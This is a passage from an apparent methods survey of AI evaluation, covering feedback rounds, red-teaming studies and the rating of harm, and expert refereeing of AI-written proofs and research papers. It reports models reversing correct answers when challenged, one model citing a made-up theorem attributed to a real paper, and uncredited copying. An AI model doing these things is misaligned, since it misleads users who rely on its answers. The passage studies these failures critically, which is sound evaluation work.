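Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used complaints from real conversations, and feedback again raised the repair rates, from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. An AI judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Its agreement with human annotators was good on the planted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poor on the real complaints (0.24), so the repair rates for real complaints are much less reliable.

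A judge of a revision needs to know which fault to look for. In 205 cases, Gemini repaired a planted fault when told how, but not when unaided. A stronger Gemini model then compared the two revisions without a description of the fault, and preferred the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. A human judge comparing two long answers without that description could easily make the same mistake.

### The critic's share of the score

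*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, tested 20 models on 586 tasks in reasoning, programming and household decision-making. On each task, a model had up to five turns, in which it could run code, and two chances to propose a solution. In the baseline condition, a simulated user responded to a wrong first solution with "Your answer is wrong." In the other condition, GPT-4 also commented on the model's work during the task, which raised success rates by 2 to 17 percentage points. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options because two chances help a guesser, but guessing still succeeds half the time on a question with four.

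Wang and colleagues then kept one model, GPT-3.5, and changed the critic. GPT-3.5 solved 36% of the tasks without comments, 51% with comments from GPT-4, and 22% with comments from the chat version of Llama 2. With the model and tasks unchanged, the choice of critic alone made a difference of 29 points. A critic that is better at the tasks does not necessarily give more useful comments. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct solved the fewest tasks of the seven critics, yet its comments raised GPT-3.5's score by 3 points, while those from a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer memory lowered it by 10.

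Human critics probably vary too, but MINT doesn't show by how much. It compared people's comments with GPT-4's, and GPT-3.5 did about equally well after one comment of either kind (32.7% and 33.6%). These averages can hide large differences between people. Human comments were also slow, at about 96 seconds each.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave newer models almost as much help as a critic can give. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, saw the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. Software masked the final answer in the critic's comments but left the intermediate steps, so a comment could lead a model through most of a calculation. Each model could keep trying for up to ten rounds.

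Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 22 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 when it received these comments, and 14 when it was told only that it was wrong. The eight extra successes depended on a critic who knew the answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the corresponding scores were 96.5% and 85.9%. Even a guesser would have reached 100% by the fourth try by crossing off each rejected option, because GPQA questions have only four. Jiang and colleagues found that on other multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

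Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and on AIME even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the level Jiang and colleagues estimated they could reach by using all the sound advice. The researchers mainly blame resistance to clear and accurate feedback. But repeating wrong answers was also part of the problem, because two Llama models improved when the researchers generated 25 answers per round and discarded those that had already proved wrong. This forced the models to try new answers without improving the criticism.

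### Correcting a mistake or giving in

Jiang and colleagues criticised only wrong answers and kept every right one, so a model's score could never fall. This design can't distinguish a model that recognises its mistakes from one that abandons any answer under pressure.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right and reverses half of the answers a tester challenges, whether they are right or wrong. If the tester challenges only the 20 wrong answers, ten become right and the score rises to 90. If the tester challenges all 100, 40 right answers also become wrong and the score falls to 50. Only the second test shows that the model is as likely to reverse a right answer as a wrong one.

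More generally, let a be the share of answers that are right at first, w the share of wrong answers that become right, and c the share of right answers that become wrong. The score changes by

(1 − a)w − ac

A tester who leaves right answers alone measures only the first term.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports the FlipFlop experiment, which challenged both right and wrong answers. The experiment ran 67,640 short conversations with ten models on seven classification tasks. In each conversation, the model chose a label, received a challenge such as "Are you sure?" and then confirmed or changed its choice. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

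GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because about 88% of its initial answers were right, which left many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The two rates therefore describe a model better than the net change does. A model that never changed its answers would lose no accuracy in this experiment, but Laban and colleagues warn that it would be no use to anyone who had found a real mistake.

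The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered the models' scores by 7.2 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. Attributing the doubt to a teacher lowered them by 22.8. Human testers who word their own challenges could easily switch between such wordings from one session to the next, so a fixed script is safer. All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems, but a new test still needs the same control.

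### What the earlier conversation does to a revision

A revised answer usually comes in a conversation that still contains the wrong one. Laban and colleagues, in the 2025 study that includes the snowball problem, examined how much the earlier turns matter. They split 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal the pieces one at a time. In the snowball problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. The simulated user resembles a tester who mentions a requirement only after reading the first answer.

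Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average scores were 39% lower when models received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. In a control, models received all the pieces as a list in a single message and kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the fall.

Most of the fall came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared a model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th. The gap more than doubled in the piecemeal conversations, while the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%. A tester who holds one long conversation may therefore see either a good result or a terrible one from the same system.

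A further experiment isolates the effect of the earlier turns. On four of the study's six types of task, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it got the list in one message and 59.1% when it got the pieces one by one. When a final message restated everything at the end of a piecemeal conversation, it scored 76.6%. That was 14 points below its single-message score, even though it had the same information and had already had several chances to answer. Laban and colleagues found that models often commit to a solution too early and then rely on it too much. After a failed revision, then, a tester can add the criticism to the original request and send it in a new conversation. If the system now succeeds, the old conversation was impairing its performance.

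The user in these conversations was another language model, and a person might have noticed the misunderstandings and cleared them up. Studies from 2026 found similar losses but disagree about the cause. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used the same three conditions with 750 questions for systems that look up documents before answering. Some of these systems lost much of their performance when the question was reworded but still sent as a single message, a loss that the researchers would have also attributed to conversation without that control.

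Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models fail because they misread what the user wants, not because they can't do the task. Results in *Found in Conversation* (2026) fit this explanation. Scores on arithmetic problems were at least 31% lower when the problems were given piecemeal, and special training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. A system that fails in a refinement round may therefore be able to do the task when it gets the full request at the start.

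### People as critics

The critics in these experiments were mostly programs. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, studied people instead, using a platform called CheckMate. Participants ranging from undergraduates to professors worked on undergraduate-level proofs with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without knowing which model they were using. They rated each response from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and for helpfulness. The published data contain 261 interactions.

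Without guidance, the participants criticised in very different ways. One only asked why a step was necessary. Another pointed out that a polynomial of degree 2 with two roots was not a counterexample, and asked for one with more roots than its degree. A third told the model to forget its previous attempt, gave it the equation to start from and told it what to divide both sides by. If all three models had then produced a correct proof, the third would have deserved the least credit.

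The two ratings also differed. One GPT-4 response got 2 for correctness because it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness because it contained the outline of a correct proof and a useful theorem. This response helps a mathematician who can repair it but could mislead a student who can't, so a helpfulness rating depends partly on the rater's skill.

CheckMate had no fixed number of rounds. Participants tended to stop when both ratings were above 4 or both were below 2. Some first went through what Collins and colleagues call "frustration cycles", in which the participant repeatedly corrected the model and it made another mistake. Average ratings fell as conversations went on, but individual conversations may not have got worse, because people who received a good proof early had already left, and a larger share of the remaining problems were hard for the models.

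### Reporting the first answer and the revision

People seldom work with an AI system for just one turn. Wang and colleagues count more than one turn in 73% of about 94,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Feedback is part of Ng's workplace test, and academic referees routinely ask for revisions. First answers can also give the wrong ranking. In MINT's baseline condition, Claude 2 solved 26.4% of tasks in one turn and Claude Instant only 12.1%, but with up to five turns Claude Instant led by 45.9% to 39.9%. (The extra turns mostly let the models run code, so they are a test of interaction in general more than of response to criticism.)

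The drawback is that a score after criticism reflects both the system and its critic. If a system reached its score with an expert's corrections, a hospital can't expect the same performance when junior staff use it. Refinement rounds are worth including for systems whose users will criticize answers and ask for revisions, but the first answer needs its own score, and the designer has to control what the critic may say.

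A tester can follow a script with three grades of criticism, first saying "That's wrong", then locating the fault, then giving the remedy. The tester records the grade at which the system succeeded. If a fault isn't covered by the script, the tester can write a new criticism, and a referee can remove any part of the solution from it before the system sees it. Using a referee slows the test, and the referee needs to know the subject. Any human control should receive the same grades of criticism and the same number of rounds.

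Testers also need to challenge right answers, in wording that doesn't assume a mistake. "Please check the melting rate" works for both right and wrong answers. Suppose a tester makes a request like this after every answer to 100 open-ended tasks.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong at first | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

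The system scores 60% on its first answers and 72% after revision, having corrected 45% of its wrong answers and changed 10% of its right ones to wrong. It was right at least once on 78 tasks. Jiang and colleagues' procedure produces this kind of score, but only a user who can recognise the right answer would benefit from all 78. The tester should also run the tasks again with a plain request to improve each answer. If the system scores 66% that way, pointing out the possible fault accounts for only six of the 12 points gained.

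A report on more than one refinement round should give the score and the number of tasks for each round. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports results this way for real patients' questions to doctors and their follow-ups. GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. The follow-ups were new questions and may have been harder, so the conversation itself may not have caused the drop. All 238 conversations had at least two follow-ups, but only 40 had a fifth follow-up, so an average at that stage covers about a sixth of the patients.

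## Red-team conversations and the rating of harm

In red teaming, people try to get harmful output from a model so that its developers can measure the problem and reduce it. The practice draws on adversarial testing in cybersecurity, as Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) note in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. A red teamer's job resembles that of the writers in Adversarial NLI, but the verdict is harder to reach because people often disagree about what is harmful, whereas checkers can usually agree on whether a statement follows from a passage. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on the scope of such exercises, their structure or how to assess their results. It warned that using red teaming to answer every regulatory concern "verges on security theater".

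### Testers who rated their own success

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early large study at Anthropic, collected 38,961 red-team conversations from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The workers didn't know which of several models they were talking to. After each conversation, they rated how successfully they had got the assistant to say something bad, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. Workers reported success about 35% of the time.

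At every turn, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. This gave a harmful response two chances to appear, so the reported success rate is probably higher than it would have been with one response per turn.

To see whether other people would give the same verdicts, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa among the four raters (the tester and the three reviewers) was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 and 4 counted as success and anything lower as failure, and to 0.55 when the tester's rating was also left out. Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. They explain that success is subjective, and that a rating can vary with the type of attack and the rater's background. Judging some conversations also required expertise the workers may not have had, such as enough chemistry to know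 whether instructions were dangerous.

The increase to 0.55 suggests that testers judged their own conversations a little differently from people who only read them. But the reviewers could discuss examples in a shared chat channel, which may have brought their ratings closer together.

One of the study's main findings depended on how harm was measured. The researchers used both the workers' ratings and a program that scored how harmless each response was. By the program's score, models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they got larger, while the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The program applies the same standard every time, but those models had been trained to do well on its score, so a good result is unsurprising. The workers' ratings avoid that problem, but they are so unreliable that a real trend might not show up in them.

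### One written rule per conversation

DeepMind gave testers of its chatbot Sparrow a narrower task. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a procedure in which a tester received one written rule, tried to steer a reasonable conversation so that Sparrow would break the rule, and then reported whether this had worked. One rule told Sparrow not to make assumptions about the user that the dialogue didn't support. If a user mentions collecting her daughter from school and the chatbot suggests that her husband cook dinner, raters may disagree about whether the answer is bad, but the rule lets them point to "husband" as an unsupported assumption.

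The tester still has a stake in the verdict and may overlook a harm that no rule covers. Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers 20 topic tags for classifying attacks, and the reviewers often chose "Other". They concluded that a fixed list is unlikely to be complete. A test can use written rules for its verdicts and also let testers report anything else that worries them.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

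The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, combined tester reports with independent ratings in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled as red teamers in late 2024. Testers tried to make a television guide reveal plot spoilers, a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions, and a travel planner state falsehoods. NIST chose spoilers as a stand-in for private or dangerous information. Spoilers are safe to work with and easy to recognise, but an application that protects them may not protect medical records.

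NIST (2025) counts it as a guardrail violation when an application releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so an application can't pass by refusing everything. In Anthropic's study, the models that were hardest to red-team tended to be harmless by being evasive, and the workers' success rating didn't penalise evasiveness.

The testers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, and how often a success was obvious. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and four of them answered the questions about risk. Before calibration, a step in which annotators receive feedback, they recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations, and were unable to decide 111 times. The calibrated labels consist of 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations fell from 29% to 18% of the decided cases, but the two sets may cover different dialogues, so something other than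 calibration could have caused the fall. The totals also can't show how well the annotators agreed.

NIST converts the answers to risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The scores for three applications on the two most similar questions were as follows.

| Application | Annotators: was there a violation? | Testers: how many attacks succeeded? |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.87 | 1.98 |
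| Television guide | 5.40 | 3.13 |
| Meal planner | 4.24 | 1.89 |

The annotators' score was higher in every case, so these figures don't suggest that testers exaggerated their success. But testers and annotators answered different questions. A tester who succeeds once in five attacks reports a low success rate, while an annotator may label the whole dialogue a violation.

In each of these examples, the application's overall score equals the highest of its scores from red teaming, ordinary use and a fixed set of prompts. The meal planner's 6.30 came from the fixed prompts, so its red-team score of 3.39 did not affect its overall score. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, caution that this way of combining scores doesn't yet capture uncertainty well enough to compare models directly. NIST has continued the programme and published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations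 in September 2026.

National AI safety institutes took a simpler approach in a joint test of AI agents, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Human annotators gave each scenario a pass or a fail, and an AI judge rated the same material. After feedback from an earlier round, the organisers kept the AI judge's verdicts off the annotators' main sheet to avoid influencing them. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's labels for the English tests. The institutes also refined their definitions of safety through discussion during the work, which can resolve ambiguities but may leave earlier and later labels following different standards.

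### Compliance and consequence

A written rule has to specify whether a model fails by complying with a harmful request or only by giving an answer that could cause harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) call the first standard instruction compliance and the second harmful consequence. In one of their examples, a model asked for fake news writes an absurd headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. The model complied, but the headline would hardly deceive anyone.

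The distinction can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, two chatbots each receive 100 harmful requests.

| | Refused | Complied, answer useless | Complied, answer useful | Success rate by compliance | Success rate by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 80 | 17 | 3 | 20% | 3% |
| Chatbot B | 90 | 2 | 8 | 10% | 8% |

Chatbot B looks safer if the test counts compliance, but it gives useful help more than twice as often.

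Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of which were failed attacks. But the other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator considered successful attacks. The evaluators' agreement with that annotator ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81. The only annotator was the paper's first author, so these figures measure agreement with one person's judgement.

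Two of the evaluators ranked the models in opposite orders. One gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while the other gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference (4.2% and 5.0%). Definitions explain only part of this disagreement, because the second evaluator also made clear mistakes, such as flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5 gave 1.3%.

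Whether a response could cause harm is closer to what a safety test is meant to measure than whether the model complied, but it's harder to judge. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, yet may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Ganguli and colleagues asked their testers how actionable the responses were and saw no clear signal in the answers. Compliance takes less expertise to recognise, and it can give an early warning, since a model that answers a harmful request with wrong instructions may give correct ones once it becomes more capable.

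Wan and colleagues varied their standard with the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, an attack succeeded if the model gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the answer had to be plausibly harmful. This compromise is reasonable, but a single success rate would mix the two standards, so each category needs its own rate. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

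### Disagreement as noise or as information

When raters disagree, one response is to train them better and tighten the rubric. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes training, feedback, calibration and quality checks intended to make the annotation repeatable. The case for this is strong when the question has a factual answer. If a recipe contains an allergen, for example, a rater who overlooks it has made a mistake.

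Others argue that some disagreement reflects real differences between groups, which an average or a majority vote can hide. *DICES Dataset* (2023) was built to study such differences and contains over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations. *Annotation alignment* (2024) uses 350 of these conversations, each rated by 112 crowdworkers from ten groups defined by race and gender.

To see how an average can hide a group's view, take a group that makes up a tenth of the raters. If 80% of its members call a conversation unsafe and 20% of everyone else does, the overall share is

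0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

A majority vote records the conversation as safe, and the 26% who objected could easily pass for careless raters.

Finding such a group takes a lot of data. With 112 raters in ten groups, each group has about 11 members. Two groups of that size would have to differ by roughly 40 percentage points on a single conversation for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so researchers have to look for patterns across many conversations. *DICES Dataset* also acknowledges that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. One way would be to have the same people rate the same conversations again some weeks later, since sincere opinions, unlike careless errors, should mostly stay the same.

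In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) described a red-teaming procedure at Google that took group differences into account. They collected 8,360 dialogues, each aimed at one rule of a safety policy, as with Sparrow. Medical professionals rated dialogues about medicine, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. When a tester had tried to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, members of that group normally rated the dialogue. Some people outside the group also rated these dialogues for comparison.

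Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members' combined rate was 45%, but the size of the combined difference is unclear because the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in its text and 39% in a table, and neither is consistent with 41% on each rule. Only 17% of the dialogues were rated by both members and outsiders, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different dialogues.

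Two people rated each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken" and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the dialogue and both explanations, then gave a rating with reasons. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings and found that arbitrators typically weighed both arguments instead of simply taking a side.

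Under this procedure, a dialogue doesn't go to an arbitrator if one rater answers "probably broken" and the other "probably not broken", because the answers are only one step apart, even though the verdicts are opposite. A designer who needs a yes or no for every dialogue could send all opposite verdicts to arbitration, but this would take more of the arbitrators' time.

Agreement in STAR was moderate: Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement coefficient, was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no verdicts. The written explanations show that raters disagreed for different reasons. Members of a targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Raters also disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and about whether the model was to blame when a tester had pushed it into a harmful answer.

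A clearer rubric can settle the questions about fiction and blame, which concern what the policy is meant to cover, but it can't settle whether a remark demeans a group, because the reaction of the people it targets is part of the harm. Training raters to ignore that reaction would raise the agreement coefficient but make the test worse at detecting hate speech. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the affected people have the stronger claim to judge such cases. But members of a group also disagree with each other, so a developer still needs a rule for turning their ratings into a decision.

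### Pay, fatigue and skill

Neither Anthropic nor Google paid testers per success. Most of Anthropic's workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that some reused templates to produce many attacks with little thought, and attributed this to the incentive to finish more tasks in less time. Weidinger and colleagues paid testers for their time so that nobody had a reason to rush. Neither study compared payment schemes, so the size of the effect is unknown. Paying per success would give testers who rate themselves a reason to exaggerate, which Adversarial NLI avoided by paying bonuses only for confirmed errors. Even when errors are confirmed, rewarding harms that are easy to identify can lead testers to find the same ones repeatedly, as Weidinger and colleagues warn.

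There is less evidence on fatigue. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged breaks and surveyed the reviewers' feelings on a scale from 0 to 4. The average for "upset" was 0.31, from 49 responses by a pool of 15 people. This low average is reassuring about their welfare, but reviewers who aren't upset can still become careless after 100 transcripts. Having reviewers rate a few early transcripts again late in a session would show whether their standards had changed.

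Ganguli and colleagues estimated the harmfulness of the responses each worker obtained, and found that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced 80% of the attacks, so a success rate calculated over all attacks mostly reflects their results. If those 50 succeeded 40% of the time and the other 250 succeeded 15% of the time, the rate over all attacks would be 35%, but the average worker's rate would be only 19%. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for differences between workers and found that their main comparisons between models still held.

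An exercise meant to find as many failures as possible can deliberately select skilled testers. A follow-up to the ARIA pilot took place at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024, and its organisers drew the red team from the pilot's 30 highest scorers. Such a team should find more failures than 30 randomly chosen people would, but its success rate would overstate how often an ordinary tester succeeds.

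## Experts refereeing AI research and proofs

Someone who rates a red-team conversation can read all of it in a few minutes, but a proof can take far longer to judge. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, about two months passed before a referee's questions exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it. An answer key wouldn't have helped the referees, because most mathematicians already believed the theorem and the referees had to check whether Wiles's argument proved it. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues point out in *First Proof* (2026) that a research question can also have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert still has to assess each answer.

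Referees usually ask for revisions before they decide. *FirstPass* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,668 complete exchanges of this kind from *Nature Communications*, each with several rounds of review. A journal can wait for the corrected paper, but the designer of an AI test must decide in advance how to score an answer with fixable flaws.

### Ten questions and no grades

In February 2026, Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each in roughly five pages or less, but the solutions had never appeared online. They posted the answers in encrypted form and made them readable about a week later, on 13 February. Anyone could try the questions on any AI system. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but had no formal grading scheme.

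According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the rules required every mathematical idea to come from the AI. But Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that the organisers didn't enforce any rules about how people worked with the systems. The introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by Kolda, one of the organisers, quotes a report that several entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues checked by mathematicians.

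OpenAI spent a week querying a model still in training, with mathematicians involved. The Sociable gives two figures from OpenAI for how many answers had a high chance of being correct, five and six, which differ over problem 2. Mathematicians had already found possible gaps in at least one of the six. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed answers to problems 3 and 10 in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, but described them as still "under audit". In the organisers' tests, public models produced correct proofs for only two of the ten problems.

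These counts aren't comparable, because different people checked the answers and the systems had different amounts of human help. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some answers nearly impossible to vet and couldn't always tell how much of the work the AI had done.

### A second round under journal rules

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) sets out a template for claims about AI's mathematical ability that includes the cost, the human supervision, the success rate and the quality of the results. The second round of First Proof, which ran from March to June 2026, provided most of these details. The organisers ran the tests themselves, allowed no human help and published the costs. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems, with one attempt at each. The organisers accepted only systems built on publicly available models and turned down offers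 to test unreleased ones, so the results may understate what the companies' best systems could do.

Thirty experts refereed the answers, which were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had written them. Two or three referees judged each answer, and an editorial board used their reports to give it one of four verdicts: "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" or "reject". The first two counted as passes.

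A flawed proof passed if it needed only minor revisions. The organisers asked referees to call revisions minor if they were so confident an expert could fix the error that nobody would need to review the correction. These categories come from journal refereeing, but there was no second round because the systems never saw the reports. One referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to fix one system's answer to problem 10. The system might have been able to fix it too, but the test didn't measure that.

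| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil, Moonshot and Momus are harnesses, software that calls a model many times to plan, write and check an answer. Moonshot used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model and cost 41 times as much as that model alone for the same number of passes. ProofCouncil, which relied mainly on the same model, produced no answer to problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers. That is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven" out of ten.

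Momus's result is harder to interpret because technical faults corrupted its run and it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had failed on all ten problems in preliminary tests. Choosing questions that a model fails can make the test unfair to that model, as it did with exam questions. The effect may be small here because the organisers discarded only two candidate problems at that stage.

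Each contributor had written down beforehand how hard the problem was for people, but this was a poor guide to how the systems would do. The contributors of problem 6 had put four to five months into the work behind it, and two systems solved it essentially without flaws. Problem 4 had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his time, and every system failed to solve it.

### Why proofs passed or failed

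ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, on random processes, differed from the human one and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. Many other answers covered routine steps in detail and then skipped the hard step. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 4 cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by Guth that contains no such theorem.

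Its answer to problem 5 contained a much less obvious error. It cited a result as true everywhere when the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with a negligible set of exceptions. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake.

A pass did not mean that a journal would have published the answer. On problem 2, the three passing answers closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, and two of them did not cite it. The editors thought this would probably get a human author's paper rejected at once. But they had told referees to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. That rule makes the verdict a better measure of whether a system can prove things, but readers who take "minor revisions" in its usual sense will think better of the answers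 than the referees did.

### Separate marks in the third round

For the third round, in October 2026, referees marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a system can now get full credit for a valid proof but a bad mark for failing to cite its sources. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of the ten answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had adequate citations.

The organisers also introduced negative marks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a scale from −1 to 1, on which an answer counts as correct if it scores 0.5 or more. If every right answer scored 1, every wrong one −1 and every blank 0, a system with probability p of being right could expect

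p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

from answering, so it should answer only when p is above one half. Siege, a proof-writing tool that Anthropic supplied for Claude Opus 5.5, withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. The number of correct answers doesn't reflect this restraint, because Siege would also have scored three out of ten if it had submitted five wrong proofs.

ProofCouncil got nine problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. MerLean, another academic harness, got four. Humanize, whose base model anyone can download and run, got none. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra each gained two problems, but ProofCouncil's figure is correct only if its missing answer in June counts as a pass.

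AI systems may well have improved between June and October, but these totals are weak evidence of how much. The problems were new, the page limit for human solutions had risen from eight to 12, and the pass rule had changed. Even if the ten problems were a random sample, seven correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems were in this round, both donate to First Proof. The organisers publish the answers, the referee reports and the logs, so other mathematicians can check whether the marks were fair.

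### Research papers judged by people who knew the question

First Proof tests only whether a system can prove a statement someone else has formulated. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents much more to decide, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects.

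Claude Opus 4.8, running in agent software called OpenClaw, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and extra computing power for experiments. It had to choose the hypotheses, run the experiments and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on a conference review form. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other paper 1 ("Strong Reject").

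David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the authors had settled on their results after the fact. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Both found the writing very hard to follow, but were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments with almost no technical help. The agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether they would work.

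Unlike First Proof's systems, the agents could also revise their work. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The study needed to be redesigned, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. One agent went through ten rounds of review and kept getting a weak reject. These results don't prove that the AI reviewers were good judges, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

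Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, using the same time and budget for model use. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so the result is unlikely to be due to a defect in OpenClaw or a weakness peculiar to Opus 4.8. The repeat doesn't show how agents would do on other questions.

Two questions are a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, failing both would rule out only success rates above about 78% at the usual 5% level. The logs are more informative than the two verdicts because they show how the agents went wrong.

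The graders were also not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may have preferred their own approach. That preference could easily affect a judgement that a paper is of limited interest, but Nguyen's complaint holds regardless, because a few failed signals don't rule out all others. Outside experts could reduce the bias by grading the agents' papers and the original ones without knowing which was which.

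### Two committees, one paper

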